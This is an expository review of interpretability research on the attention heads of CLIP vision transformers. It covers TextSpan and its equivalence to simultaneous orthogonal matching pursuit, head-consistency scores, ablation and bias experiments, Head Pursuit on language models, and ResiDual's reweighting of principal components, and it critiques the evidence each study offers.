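Basile and colleagues showed that TextSpan is almost identical to simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit (SOMP), an older method from signal processing. SOMP extends matching pursuit, which rebuilds a vector from a few entries of a fixed dictionary. Matching pursuit picks the entry with the largest dot product, subtracts that entry's share and repeats this on the remainder, called the residual. Orthogonal matching pursuit also recalculates the weights of all the chosen entries after each pick. SOMP does this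 for many vectors together and picks entries that suit the whole collection. In TextSpan, the vectors are one head's contributions for different images, and the dictionary is the pool of descriptions.

The procedures look different because SOMP never alters its dictionary, whereas TextSpan subtracts each chosen direction from the remaining descriptions. The proof that this makes no difference goes by induction. Suppose that both methods have picked the same entries so far and have the same residual *e* for each image. Split each original description *r* into a part $r_\parallel$ inside the span of the chosen entries and a part $r_\perp$ perpendicular to it. Both methods have already removed everything in that span from *e*, so

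$$\langle r, e \rangle = \langle r_\parallel, e \rangle + \langle r_\perp, e \rangle = \langle r_\perp, e \rangle$$

SOMP computes the left side and TextSpan the right side, so both pick the same next entry. Their residuals also stay equal because subtracting the perpendicular remainders one after another removes the same subspace as projecting out all the chosen entries at once.

TextSpan modifies SOMP in two other ways. It first filters the dictionary by projecting it onto the head's leading principal components, and it ranks descriptions by the variance of their dot products instead of the sum of their absolute values. The ranking rule matters when a head's average contribution is not zero. For example, one description might have a dot product of 1 for every image, while another has a dot product of 3 for a tenth of the images and 0 for the rest. Their average absolute values are 1 and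 0.3, so SOMP would pick the first. TextSpan would pick the second, which distinguishes some images from others, because the variances are 0 and 0.81.

### How much of the model the descriptions preserve

Gandelsman and colleagues built their pool by asking ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) for short descriptions of characteristics that could apply to a wide range of images. After seeing the first results, they asked for more examples of patterns they had noticed, such as colours and letters. The final pool has 3,498 sentences.

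Gandelsman et al. ran TextSpan on the 64 heads in the last four layers of ViT-L. They replaced each head's contribution with its projection onto the chosen text directions, and replaced all other components with their means across images. With 60 descriptions per head, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 72.77%, compared with 75.25% for the unchanged model. Some of this loss is unrelated to the descriptions, since replacing the MLP terms alone with their means reduced accuracy to 74.12%.

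This is weaker evidence for the names than it looks. Apart from bias and normalisation terms, a head in ViT-L writes to only 64 dimensions. Sixty independent directions inside that subspace span all but about four of its dimensions, so they would preserve most of the head's contribution whatever the phrases meant.

Gandelsman and colleagues also tried the 3,498 most common English words and 3,498 random vectors as pools. The general pool of ChatGPT sentences gave higher accuracy than either at every size they tested, from 10 to 60 descriptions per head. A larger pool of 28,767 sentences, which ChatGPT wrote from the names of the ImageNet classes, did better still when each head had few descriptions. At 60 descriptions, the two ChatGPT pools gave about the same accuracy, as expected once the directions span nearly all of the subspace.

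Some of the lists have a clear theme. The first five descriptions for head 1 of layer 22 are a semicircular arch, an isosceles triangle, an oval, a rectangular object and a sphere. For head 7 of the same layer, four of the five concern the seasons. Gandelsman and colleagues checked the names by retrieving the images whose contributions had the largest dot product with each description, and found that most of them fitted. They also traced descriptions back to image patches. In one photograph, the patches showing the Eiffel Tower contributed most to "Photo taken in Paris, France" in a location head. These checks are qualitative, but they do not depend on how many dimensions the text directions fill.

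### Removing the location heads

Gandelsman and colleagues also used the names to change the model's behavior. The Waterbirds dataset shows waterbirds and landbirds on water or land backgrounds. A model that relies on the background will misclassify a landbird on water, so the usual measure is accuracy on the worst of the four combinations. They used the TextSpan lists to mark by hand the heads concerned with geographic locations or types of place, then replaced the direct effects of those heads with their averages. For comparison, they did the same with ten random heads, repeated this five times and kept the best result.

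| Model | Unchanged | Location heads averaged | Best of five random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 45.6% | 57.5% | 52.3% |
| ViT-L-14 | 47.7% | 72.9% | 57.7% |
| ViT-H-14 | 37.2% | 43.3% | 37.0% |

In ViT-L, accuracy rose from 47.7% to 72.9% for landbirds on water and from 66.2% to 77.8% for waterbirds on land. It changed by at most one point for birds on their usual background. In ViT-H, accuracy for waterbirds on water fell from 69.8% to 62.3%. This pattern fits the heads' labels, since removing background information should help when the background is misleading and may hurt when it is useful.

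In ViT-L, the best random set of heads gained 10 points, so only about 15 of the 25 points depend on choosing location heads. That difference may understate the value of the labels, because many of the late heads are labeled with places and a random set probably included a few. The experiment shows that the chosen heads carry background information, but it can't rule out that they carry other information too, since it measured only how well the model tells two groups of birds apart.

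Many other heads have no obvious label. The list for head 10 of layer 20 consists of a bowl, a bottle, "nostalgic pathways", a laptop and a reflective ocean view. Gandelsman and colleagues give three explanations for such lists, and each leads to a different prediction. If the pool lacks the right phrase, a better pool should give a coherent list. If the head has a clear role only in combination with others, analysing their joint output should reveal it. If the head corresponds to no coherent property, neither change will help. They compared their pools by classification accuracy, which does not distinguish between these explanations.

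### Scores for mixed heads

In *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models*, Madasu, Lal and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how clear the roles of heads are. They ran TextSpan on the last four layers of six CLIP models, three from OpenAI and three from OpenCLIP. They then gave each head a single label, such as "colors" or "locations", based on its TextSpan descriptions. They labelled five heads by hand and had ChatGPT label the rest, with those five as examples.

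From these labels, Madasu and colleagues computed an entanglement score, defined as the mean frequency with which heads share a label. It would be zero if every head had a different label. The scores ranged from 0.343 to 0.541, and both large models scored lower than all four base models. They take this to mean that larger models are easier to interpret.

The entanglement score measures how much heads duplicate one another's roles, as judged by their labels, rather than polysemy. Two heads that respond only to letters would raise the score even though each is monosemantic. A head that mixes dogs, bridges and castle walls would not raise it if its label were unique. The score also depends on how broad the labels are. If ChatGPT had labeled two heads "warm colors" and "grey tones" instead of labeling both "colors", the score would have been lower with no change in the model.

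The same study's association score is more relevant to whether heads mix concepts. The researchers judged by hand whether each head's descriptions matched its label, and the score is the share of heads with at least three matches. It was 56% in the large OpenCLIP model but only 15% in one of the small ones.

Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025), in *Pruning the Paradox*, developed this into a Concept Consistency Score. Three language models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet) judge whether each of a head's first five descriptions fits its label, and a description counts only if all three agree that it does:

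$$\mathrm{CCS}(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \mathbb{1}\left[T_i \text{ fits the label of head } h\right]$$

A head with five matches has high consistency, and a head with zero or one match has low consistency. To check the language models' judgments, one of the researchers also rated 100 descriptions. The researcher's agreement with the models was above 0.8 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

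The table compares the results of the two studies. The column for three or more matches is the sum of the published shares of heads with three, four and five matches.

| Model | Training data | Entanglement (2024) | Association (2024) | Three or more match (2025) | All five match (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32 | OpenAI | 0.437 | 0.437 | 0.750 | 0.167 |
| ViT-B-32 | DataComp | 0.520 | 0.145 | 0.626 | 0.229 |
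| ViT-B-16 | OpenAI | 0.500 | 0.354 | 0.792 | 0.208 |
| ViT-B-16 | LAION-2B | 0.541 | 0.166 | 0.771 | 0.271 |
| ViT-L-14 | OpenAI | 0.359 | 0.453 | 0.657 | 0.250 |
| ViT-L-14 | LAION-2B | 0.343 | 0.562 | 0.844 | 0.328 |

Between a sixth and a third of the late heads are consistent by the strictest standard, which requires every description to fit the head's label. However, a single description that does not fit is weak evidence that a head is polysemous. The advantage of larger models is also less clear than in the earlier study. In the large OpenAI model, 17% of heads have zero or one match, a higher share than in any of the base models.

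The association score and the share of heads with three or more matches appear to apply the same criterion to the same six models, but the results differ widely. For ViT-B-16 trained on LAION-2B, the association score is 17%, while the 2025 share is 77%. The models also rank differently. Among the small models, those from OpenCLIP had lower association scores than those from OpenAI, but in 2025 they had more heads with five matches. The 2025 study required three judges to agree, which should have made its score stricter, so the gap probably comes from the labels or from more lenient judgements about what fits them.

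### The influence of the pool and the labels

The published labels suggest how this could happen. In ViT-B-16 trained on LAION-2B, 13 of the 48 heads have five matches. Four of these are labeled "Descriptions" or "Descriptive", and two others are labeled "Themes" and "Aesthetics". Almost any phrase in the pool describes an image, so a head with such a label can get a perfect score without having a specific role. The high agreement between the judges and the human rater shows that they apply a given label in the same way, but they could agree even if the label were too broad to be informative.

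None of the scores weights the descriptions by how much variance they explain. If the first description explains most of a head's variance and the other four explain very little, the head may be close to monosemantic, but it would still score low if those four were unrelated phrases. A score can also be too high, because five descriptions can't cover a 64-dimensional subspace. A head whose first five descriptions are all letters may represent something else along its remaining directions.

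The pool affects the lists before any labelling. Because Gandelsman and colleagues added phrases for patterns they had already seen, a head that responds to letters has many matching phrases, while a head that responds to an equally specific property they hadn't noticed may have none. TextSpan will still return phrases for the second head, whichever ones happen to vary with its output. Some phrases in the pool are also too vague to name a visible property. "Serendipitous discovery" is among the first five descriptions of two heads, in one case next to the letters N and J, and it is unclear what a match with such a phrase means.

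To tell whether a head mixes concepts, the pool has a gap, or a phrase is uninformative, one would need to rerun TextSpan on the same head with different pools of text descriptions and check which parts of the list remain.

### Ablation as a test of polysemy

The text lists show which phrases vary along with a head's output, but not whether the model uses that variation. One can instead define a head as polysemous if ablating it harms the model's performance on several unrelated concepts, and as monosemantic if it harms performance on only one.

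This definition does not need a pool of phrases, but it does need a separate test for each concept. It can miss a polysemous head if other heads carry the same information, because removing that head may do no visible harm. It can also wrongly count a head as polysemous if the head represents one general property, such as texture, because removing it may affect many classes that have nothing else in common.

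The pruning experiments in the 2025 study come close to such a test, but they remove groups of heads. Madasu and colleagues set the attention weights of the chosen heads to zero, which also changes the input to later layers, so the experiments measure more than the direct effect. In the OpenAI version of ViT-B-16, pruning the location heads reduced accuracy on Country-211, a test of naming the country where a photograph was taken, from 22.8% to 14.1%. Pruning heads with unrelated labels had little effect. This model's list of high-consistency heads includes only one labelled "Locations" and two labelled "Settings", so a small number of heads probably caused the drop.

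Madasu and colleagues also pruned all high-consistency heads at once and, separately, the low-consistency heads. In the same model, accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, fell from 78.1% to 63.9% without the high-consistency heads and to 76.4% without the low-consistency heads. They conclude that consistent heads are critical to performance. On CIFAR-10, however, pruning the low-consistency heads lowered accuracy slightly more than pruning the high-consistency heads in two of the six models, and clearly more in a third. In that third model, ViT-B-16 trained on LAION-2B, accuracy fell from 82.8% to 75.4% without the low-consistency heads and to 78.9% without the high-consistency heads.

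The two groups also differ in size, with ten high-consistency heads and four low-consistency heads in the OpenAI ViT-B-16. As a control, Madasu and colleagues pruned equal numbers of random heads, which caused smaller losses than pruning the high-consistency heads. However, they do not report choosing the random heads from the same layers, and six of the ten high-consistency heads are in the last layer. Some of the difference could therefore come from the heads' location rather than their consistency.

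### Demographic bias in individual heads

A head with a clear role may still carry unwanted associations. To test this, Madasu and colleagues gave CLIP neutral prompts for 104 occupations and measured how unevenly the best-matching face images were distributed by race and gender. They used MaxSkew, which rises as one group becomes more over-represented. On FairFace, a collection of labelled face photographs, pruning the high-consistency heads of the OpenAI ViT-B-16 lowered the skew from 64.6 to 55.6 for race and from 40.2 to 38.2 for gender. Gender skew fell in all six models, though very little in some. Race skew rose slightly in the large OpenAI model, from 59.3 to 59.8.

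Madasu and colleagues conclude that high-consistency heads are the main contributors to social bias. Their experiment does not establish this, because they compare only the unchanged model and the model without those heads. Pruning also makes the model less accurate, and a model that links images to occupations less reliably may show less skew no matter which heads are removed.

Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) included the missing control in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*. They studied the ViT-L-14 model trained on LAION-2B, using 25,416 photographs of people in 42 professions. They added one entry for each profession and six for gender and age groups to TextSpan's general pool of 3,497 descriptions. If a gender entry appears among a head's first 20 descriptions, TextSpan chose it over thousands of other phrases that could have explained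 the same variation.

They used a separate procedure to select heads. For each head and profession, they averaged the head's contributions over all images of that profession, then computed the cosine similarity of this average to the text for the profession and to the text for each demographic group. A head became a candidate if one group clearly stood out from the others and the similarity to the profession was not negligible. This picked out four heads for gender, all in the last three layers.

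Yasser and colleagues measured bias as how strongly the predicted profession depends on the person's gender, using Cramér's *V*, which runs from 0 to 1. Replacing the four heads' contributions with their averages lowered *V* from 0.381 to 0.362 and raised accuracy from 64.3% to 64.7%. Doing the same to random sets of four heads from the same layers left *V* at 0.381 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.002.

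The effect was much larger for some professions. The unchanged model classified 78% of female doctors as nurses, compared with 39% of male doctors. Averaging out head 4 of layer 23 alone reduced *V* for doctors from 0.399 to 0.237 and raised the share of female doctors that the model recognised from 13% to 26%. Averaging out all four heads lowered accuracy on actual nurses by 5.4 points. Yasser and colleagues therefore treat ablation as a way to locate the bias, not to remove it.

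The random control somewhat favors the selected heads. Yasser and colleagues chose the two thresholds in their selection rule by trying 2,400 combinations and keeping the one that gave the lowest *V* without a loss of accuracy. The random sets did not go through a comparable search. Yasser and colleagues acknowledge the risk of circularity, but point out that the search varied only the thresholds, and that the TextSpan lists and the changes within each profession provide separate evidence.

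The original lists from Gandelsman and colleagues, made for a model of the same type and training data, offer a further check on two of the four heads. The first two descriptions for head 2 of layer 21 are "A photo of a woman" and "A photo of a man", even though nobody had added demographic entries to that pool. The list for head 14 of layer 22 has a silver colour, light and shadow, and a white colour near the top. Averaging out this head alone did not reduce the bias for doctors, so in this case the text list was a better guide to the head's effect than the similarity ranking.

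Age bias was harder to locate. The three heads that the procedure selected lowered *V* for age only slightly, from 0.224 to 0.222. For guards, the profession with the largest age disparity, *V* rose. Age bias may be spread over many heads, or the selection procedure may work less well for age.

Head 4 of layer 23 was a candidate for both gender and age. Averaging it out reduced gender bias but slightly increased age bias among guards, so by the ablation-based definition it looks polysemous. It could instead have a single role, representing people's appearance, which includes both attributes. Averaging out the whole head removes every direction at once, so it cannot distinguish these possibilities. That would require removing the gender and age directions separately.

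### Models without a shared text space

TextSpan requires a text encoder that shares a space with the image encoder, so it cannot be applied to models such as DINOv2. In 2024, Balasubramanian and colleagues extended the approach to vision transformers trained on images alone and to components other than attention heads. According to Basile and colleagues, the extension uses a scoring function and estimates a transformation that aligns the model's space with the text space. With this extension, an unclear label could also result from poor alignment.

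Models that generate text have an unembedding matrix, which provides another source of named directions. Each row is the vector for one token, a word or piece of a word, and the model chooses its next token by comparing its final state with these vectors. *Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) uses this matrix as the dictionary and runs SOMP on the contributions of each head. The logit lens, an earlier and simpler tool, compares a single internal state with all the token vectors, which amounts to one step of matching pursuit on one example. SOMP uses many examples and picks several tokens in turn, each of which has to explain something that the earlier ones did not.

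In the language model Mistral-7B, the first five tokens were all months for one head and all nationalities for another. Basile and colleagues also use the method to search for heads that represent a given concept. They keep only the dictionary rows for a list of relevant words, such as country names, and then rank the heads by the share of their variance that SOMP can explain with those words alone. Unlike the scores based on labels, this ranking reflects how much of the head's output the concept covers.

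To test the ranking, they reversed the sign of the selected heads' contributions and compared the effect with that of random heads from the same layers. Reversing eight heads, or 0.8% of the total, clearly reduced Mistral's performance on trivia questions whose answer was a country. Performance on other questions declined more slowly. Reversing heads chosen with the logit lens reduced performance equally on both kinds of question, so those heads mattered for answering questions but were not specific to countries.

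The experiments with images used LLaVA-NeXT-7B, in which a language model receives the output of an image encoder as additional tokens. Reversing 16 heads that Basile and colleagues had selected for colour removed nearly all colour words from the model's captions, but the captions kept more than 80% of their original score on a standard measure of similarity to human descriptions. Multiplying the contributions of 32 selected heads by five increased the number of colour words by more than 60%.

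Basile and colleagues also selected heads for one image classification task, reversed them, and measured the damage to other tasks. The heads selected for handwritten digits overlapped strongly with those for house numbers, and reversing either set also harmed traffic sign recognition. The three kinds of image look very different, but all contain numbers. Such heads could appear polysemous if judged by a list of damaged tasks, although a single concept may explain all the damage.

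These results concern heads in the language model, not the image encoder, so they do not show how mixed the heads of a vision transformer are. Reversing a contribution is also a stronger intervention than removing it, because it pushes the model's state in the opposite direction. Basile and colleagues note that an incomplete list of words can lead to selecting the wrong heads, and that a sum of fixed directions may miss non-linear structure in what a head represents. Both limits apply equally to TextSpan.

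## ResiDual: principal components of each attention head

TextSpan searches for the variation in a head's output among directions that already have names. ResiDual, by Basile and colleagues, instead finds the directions of greatest variance first, by applying PCA to the contributions of each attention head, and then uses text descriptions to name some of these components. It also learns a weight for each component to improve image classification.

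Basile and colleagues recorded the contributions on 80,000 ImageNet training images in five vision transformers of size ViT-Large: OpenAI's CLIP, OpenCLIP, DINOv2, BLIP (another model that learned from captioned images) and a standard vision transformer with supervised training. The first component explained between 39% and 66% of the variance in the first layer, depending on the model, but only 8% to 14% in the last, averaged over the heads of each layer. A late head's output therefore varies in many directions, and its first component is a small part of what there is to interpret. They also estimated the intrinsic dimension of the contributions, the smallest number of variables needed to describe them, and concluded that the outputs of late heads lie on curved sets, which PCA can only approximate.

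### Naming the first component

Because TextSpan is a linear method, Basile and colleagues wanted to know whether its lists mostly describe the first principal component. They tested this on the 64 heads in the last four layers of OpenCLIP's ViT-L, with the same pool of descriptions that Gandelsman and colleagues had used. TextSpan takes a whole set of contributions as input, whereas a principal component is a single vector, so they used orthogonal matching pursuit, the single-vector form of SOMP, for the component. After five rounds, it has approximated the first component $p_1$ as

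$$p_1 \approx \sum_{j=1}^{5} w_j r_j$$

where $r_j$ are the encodings of the chosen descriptions and $w_j$ are their weights. Some of these weights may be negative, and PCA determines a component only up to its sign. A phrase in the list may therefore describe the images at either end of the component.

To compare this list with the TextSpan list for the same head, they computed an agreement score:

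$$Z = \frac{|\mathrm{sim}(\mathrm{TS}, \mathrm{OMP}_1) - \mu|}{\sigma}$$

Here sim is the cosine similarity between the two sets of descriptions, $\mu$ is the average similarity between the TextSpan descriptions and the whole pool, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that similarity. If $\mu$ were 0.5 and $\sigma$ were 0.1, two lists with a similarity of either 0.7 or 0.3 would score 2, because the formula takes the absolute value. One therefore has to read the lists to know whether a high score means agreement.

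The table shows the four heads that Basile and colleagues chose as examples.

| Head | TextSpan, whole head | Matching pursuit, first component | *Z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of layer 22 | Letters F, V, D, T, X | Letters F, P, T, X, B | 4.93 |
| 11 of layer 21 | Cyprus, Ontario, Rio de Janeiro, Arizona desert, Scottish highlands | Cyprus, Canadian lakes, Florida Everglades, New England, cosy indoor scene | 2.73 |
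| 2 of layer 23 | Prairie grouse, penguin, magnolia, dogs, cats | Feline, dogs, furry animal, Grand Canyon, cats | 1.91 |
| 8 of layer 20 | Galápagos Islands, Norway, evocative beauty, urban energy, a skirt | Unspoiled beauty, Portugal, autumn leaves, candid gaze, Cyprus | 0.02 |

For the letters head, both methods return only letters. Basile and colleagues conclude that in some heads the first component captures nearly all the essential information about the head's role. By contrast, the two lists for head 8 of layer 20 are no more similar than the TextSpan list and an average phrase from the pool, although both include phrases about places and beauty. Basile and colleagues infer that this head's role is spread over several components. In the paper's text, this head is labelled "head 20 from layer 8". *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026), a doctoral thesis by one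 of the study's two lead authors, corrects the label.

The animal head lies between these extremes. TextSpan's list for the whole head includes two birds, while the list for the first component has only furry animals and the Grand Canyon. The first component may therefore represent mammals, and other components may represent birds.

High agreement was uncommon. Of the 64 heads, 14 scored 2 or more and 29 scored below 1, and the median was about 1.2. In layer 20, only one of the 16 heads reached 2.

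However, the score is a poor indicator of which heads have a clear role. Head 4 of layer 21, whose TextSpan list mixes dogs, a bridge and the letter R, scored 1.38, while head 11 of layer 22, whose descriptions concern grey, sepia and similar tones, scored only 0.58. The wording of the pool probably affects the score too. The pool contains many sentences of the form "A photo with the letter F", but has no such template for beauty or atmosphere. The letter sentences differ by one character and are likely to have similar encodings, so two lists of letters will agree closely even if they name different letters.

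The test also doesn't fully support the conclusion about the letters head. In layer 22, the first component explains 11% of a head's variance on average. The five phrases that matched the letters head's first component suggest that it concerns letters, but they don't show what the other 63 components represent. The second component, for example, matched a mixture of letters and scenery.

### Comparing a head's components across datasets

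Principal components depend on the images as well as the model, so a component found on ImageNet might not appear on other images. To check this, Basile and colleagues ran PCA on each head separately for ImageNet and 13 other image datasets, then measured how similar the resulting components were. The other datasets included scenes, cars, drawings, satellite photographs, handwritten digits and one set of random pixels.

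Their measure adapts principal angles, a standard way to compare two subspaces. Let $u_i$ be a head's components on ImageNet and $v_j$ its components on the other dataset. Each component has length one and a weight, $w_i$ or $w'_j$, such as its singular value. The procedure finds the pair with the largest dot product and records the spectral cosine similarity

$$s_n = (u_i \cdot v_j)\, w_i\, w'_j$$

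It then removes both components from the search and repeats until one set runs out. The final score is

$$\mathrm{sim} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_n s_n^2}{\sum_n (w_n w'_n)^2}}$$

with the weights in the denominator in decreasing order. Because the sign of a component is arbitrary, the dot products also need an absolute value or a fixed sign convention, which the printed formula omits.

Suppose a head has two components with weights 2 and 1 on both datasets. If the axes and their order agree, the score is 1. If the axes agree but their order is reversed, both values of $s_n$ equal 2 and the score is $\sqrt{8/17}$, or 0.69. Rotating the axes also lowers the score. Two pairs of equally weighted components that lie 45 degrees apart in the same plane score 0.71, even though the principal angles between their planes are zero. A low score can therefore mean that the head responds to different properties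 on the two datasets, or that several variances are so close that PCA returned different axes by chance.

The score can compare datasets that differ in size and share no images. In OpenCLIP's ViT-L, the scene dataset SUN397 was the most similar to ImageNet on average, while handwritten digits and random pixels were the least similar. The order of the datasets was almost the same in the other models, with an average correlation of 0.97. Heads in the first layers had nearly identical components on most datasets, which fits the view that they extract simple visual patterns. Similarity fell with depth, and in the last layers only a few heads stood out for each dataset.

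Basile and colleagues named three of these heads by running SOMP on their contributions:

- **Seasons (head 7 of layer 22).** The descriptions include a winter wonderland and photos taken in summer, fall and spring. The head stood out on datasets with outdoor scenery, including SUN397, the traffic sign photographs of GTSRB and, most clearly, the satellite images of EuroSAT.
- **Shades of grey (head 11 of layer 22).** The descriptions include charcoal grey, sepia and high-contrast black and white. This head's components differed greatly between ImageNet and ImageNet-Sketch, which contains greyscale drawings of the ImageNet classes.
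- **Numbers (head 10 of layer 23).** The descriptions include the number 9, the number fifteen and images with four people or six subjects. The head stood out on two sets of digits, the handwritten MNIST and the house numbers of SVHN.

ResiDual describes the season and number heads as highly activated on these datasets, but the score measures whether a head varies along the same axes as on ImageNet, not how strongly it activates. The grey-shade head stood out for its low similarity, probably because drawings without colour lack much of the variation that this head responds to in photographs. A head can therefore stand out for a high or a low score, and only the text descriptions suggest what its role might be.

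The random pixels were a check on specificity. Head 1 of layer 23 stood out on both sets of digits, like the number head, but it also stood out on random pixels, so Basile and colleagues considered it less specific. The number head's descriptions cover both counting people and reading digits, so whether it is monosemantic depends on the observer.

Components that recur across datasets are less likely to be artifacts of ImageNet, but they could still combine concepts. In the earlier example of two concepts 60 degrees apart, PCA returns the same two blends on any dataset where the concepts are independent and equally strong.

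### One weight per head

CLIP adds up the contributions of all its heads with equal weight, including heads irrelevant to the task. Basile and colleagues first tested whether a small selection of heads would do as well as the whole model. They kept 5% of the heads (about 19 of the 384 in OpenCLIP's ViT-L), set every other term in the residual-stream sum to zero, and measured zero-shot accuracy on ten of the datasets.

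The unmodified model had an average accuracy of 0.70. Keeping only the heads whose contributions correlated most strongly with the full output, which needs no labels, gave 0.71. Choosing heads by their individual accuracy on labelled images gave 0.73, while choosing them at random gave 0.33. A small, well-chosen group of heads can therefore match the whole model on these tasks.

Keeping all the heads and removing everything else gave only 0.62. This loss is larger than the one Gandelsman and colleagues found on ImageNet when they replaced the MLP outputs with their averages. Part of the difference may come from the method, since setting a term to zero also removes its average.

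Basile and colleagues then learned a separate weight for every head by gradient descent, which raised average accuracy to 0.84. Accuracy rose from 0.54 to 0.97 on MNIST and from 0.64 to 0.95 on EuroSAT. These gains suggest that the heads already carried much of the information needed for both tasks, but the unweighted sum obscured it.

### The ResiDual formula

A single weight amplifies or suppresses everything a head contributes. ResiDual instead assigns a weight to each principal component:

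$$\mathrm{RD}(X) = \Phi^{-1}\, \mathrm{diag}(\lambda)\, \Phi\, (X - \mu)^\top$$

The matrix *X* holds the contributions of one unit, either a head or an MLP, with one row per image. The vector $\mu$ is the unit's average contribution on ImageNet, and subtracting it centres the data. The rows of $\Phi$ are the unit's principal components, also computed on ImageNet, so multiplying by $\Phi$ gives each image's coordinates along those components. The diagonal matrix diag($\lambda$) multiplies the *k*th coordinate by a learned weight $\lambda_k$. Multiplying by $\Phi^{-1}$ then converts the coordinates back to the original axes.

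For the contribution *x* of a unit to a single image, the same calculation is

$$\mathrm{RD}(x) = \sum_k \lambda_k \,\langle x - \mu,\, p_k \rangle\, p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the *k*th component. A weight of 0 removes a component and a weight above 1 amplifies it. The transformed contributions of all the units add up to the new image representation.

The inverse $\Phi^{-1}$ exists only if $\Phi$ is square, but Basile and colleagues also tested a version that keeps only the leading components. Maiorca therefore writes the transpose $\Phi^\top$ instead. The transpose equals the inverse when all components are present, because they are orthogonal and have length one, and it still works when some are missing.

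When every weight is 1, the formula returns $x - \mu$, so it does not quite restore the original model. Removing the average contributions shifts the scores of different classes by different amounts, which could change accuracy even without learned weights.

### Accuracy with weighted components

Basile and colleagues trained the weights separately on each dataset for at most 30 passes, stopping early if validation accuracy stopped improving. They kept the text encodings and components fixed. They compared several versions of ResiDual with a linear aligner, which multiplies the model's output by a learned matrix. The table gives the results for OpenCLIP's ViT-L. The number of head weights follows from the model's architecture.

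| Method | Learned parameters | Average accuracy | SVHN accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| One weight per head | 384 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Weights on the output's components | 768 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Weights on leading head components | 13,200 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Weights on all components of all units | 43,000 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Linear map of the output | 590,000 | 0.91 | 0.75 |

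The parameter counts show how detailed each method is. The 384 heads have 64 components each and the 24 MLPs have 768 each, for a total of about 43,000. The heads-only version keeps enough components to explain 90% of each head's variance, or about 34 per head on average. The linear map is a 768 by 768 matrix.

Weighting the leading principal components of each head, instead of whole heads, raised average accuracy by 7 points. About two thirds of this gain came from three datasets: GTSRB (0.75 to 0.92), SVHN, and the texture dataset DTD (0.69 to 0.83). Both versions reached 0.98 on CIFAR-10. Adding the MLPs and the remaining head components more than tripled the number of weights but improved average accuracy by only one point.

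ResiDual with all components also did slightly better than the linear map, with less than a tenth of the parameters. The difference in accuracy comes entirely from SVHN, as both methods average 0.92 on the other nine datasets.

### House numbers and information lost in the sum

On SVHN, ResiDual outperformed the linear map in all three models that Basile and colleagues tested. Its accuracy was 0.86 against 0.75 in OpenCLIP, 0.86 against 0.77 in OpenAI's CLIP, and 0.81 against 0.65 in BLIP. The researchers suggest that the output lacks features needed for this task, even though individual units contain them.

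The output could lose such features because it is a sum. Suppose that one head writes the strength *a* of a digit along a direction *v*, while another head writes an unrelated quantity *b* along the same direction. The output then contains only $(a + b)v$, and no linear map can recover *a* from it. ResiDual acts before the addition, so it can give the second head's component a weight of zero. If $U_i$ is the contribution of unit *i*, the two methods compute

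$$A \sum_i U_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_i A_i U_i$$

ResiDual applies a different matrix $A_i$ to each unit, whereas the linear map applies the same matrix *A* to all of them. ResiDual can therefore separate contributions that the linear map transforms in the same way, even though each $A_i$ can only rescale along fixed axes.

Basile and colleagues support their explanation with the version that weights only the output's components, which scores 0.64 on SVHN, 22 points below full ResiDual. But this version is also 15 points worse on DTD, where the linear map does as well as ResiDual, so the output must contain the information needed for DTD. The version may score low simply because its 768 weights are not flexible enough. The gap between ResiDual and the linear map is better evidence, although the two methods may also differ in how easily they train.

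### Accuracy as evidence about components

Basile and colleagues base ResiDual on the claim that a head's principal components essentially encode its specialisation. ResiDual improves accuracy, but the experiments do not test whether each component holds one concept.

ResiDual learns its weights from labelled images, and the version limited to heads has about 34 component weights for every head weight. With so many more weights, it would probably fit the labels better along almost any axes. The number of parameters can't explain everything, since the linear map has many more and does no better. But the linear map acts on the output, so comparing it with ResiDual doesn't isolate the effect of using principal components.

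A more direct control would randomly rotate each head's axes within the subspace that the head writes to, then train the same number of weights. If the rotated axes gave equal accuracy, the gain would come from having many weights per head rather than from using the principal components. The three reference methods in the main comparison (the unmodified model, the linear map and full fine-tuning) don't test this.

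Even if principal components outperformed random axes, they could still mix concepts. In the example of snow and wheels 60 degrees apart, an image's coordinates on the two components are $0.866\,(a_1 + a_2)$ and $0.5\,(a_1 - a_2)$, where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the strengths of snow and wheels.

Suppose a zero-shot classifier chooses between "snow" and "wheels", and the difference between the two text vectors points along $p_1 + p_2$. Its score is then the sum of the two coordinates, and a positive score means "snow". An image with only snow, at strength 1, scores 1.37, so the classifier labels it correctly. An image with only wheels, also at strength 1, scores 0.866 − 0.5 = 0.37, so the classifier wrongly labels it "snow".

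Setting $\lambda_1 = 0$ removes the first component. The scores become 0.5 for snow and −0.5 for wheels, and both answers are correct. Learned weights would improve accuracy from 50% to 100% on these two images, even though both components mix the same two concepts. The remaining component is useful because it contrasts the concepts, which a monosemantic component could not do by itself.

The accuracy gains show that some components of a single head are more useful for a task than others, and that the heads contain information which the ordinary output uses poorly. Testing whether a component is monosemantic would require examining it individually, for instance by removing it and measuring which concepts the model can no longer recognise.

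### Corrections and related work in 2025 and 2026

No independent group appears to have repeated the reweighting experiments. Maiorca's thesis restates them with the same accuracy figures but words some claims more carefully. The original paper puts ResiDual's advantage over the linear map on SVHN at about 10% in all models, while the thesis gives a range of 0.09 to 0.16. The thesis also says that the linear map comes close to full fine-tuning on most datasets, while the original paper makes the claim without limiting it to most datasets. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026), one of the few later works on CLIP's attention heads to mention the original study, cites its finding that some late heads read letters, but the citation is not a test of those heads' principal components.

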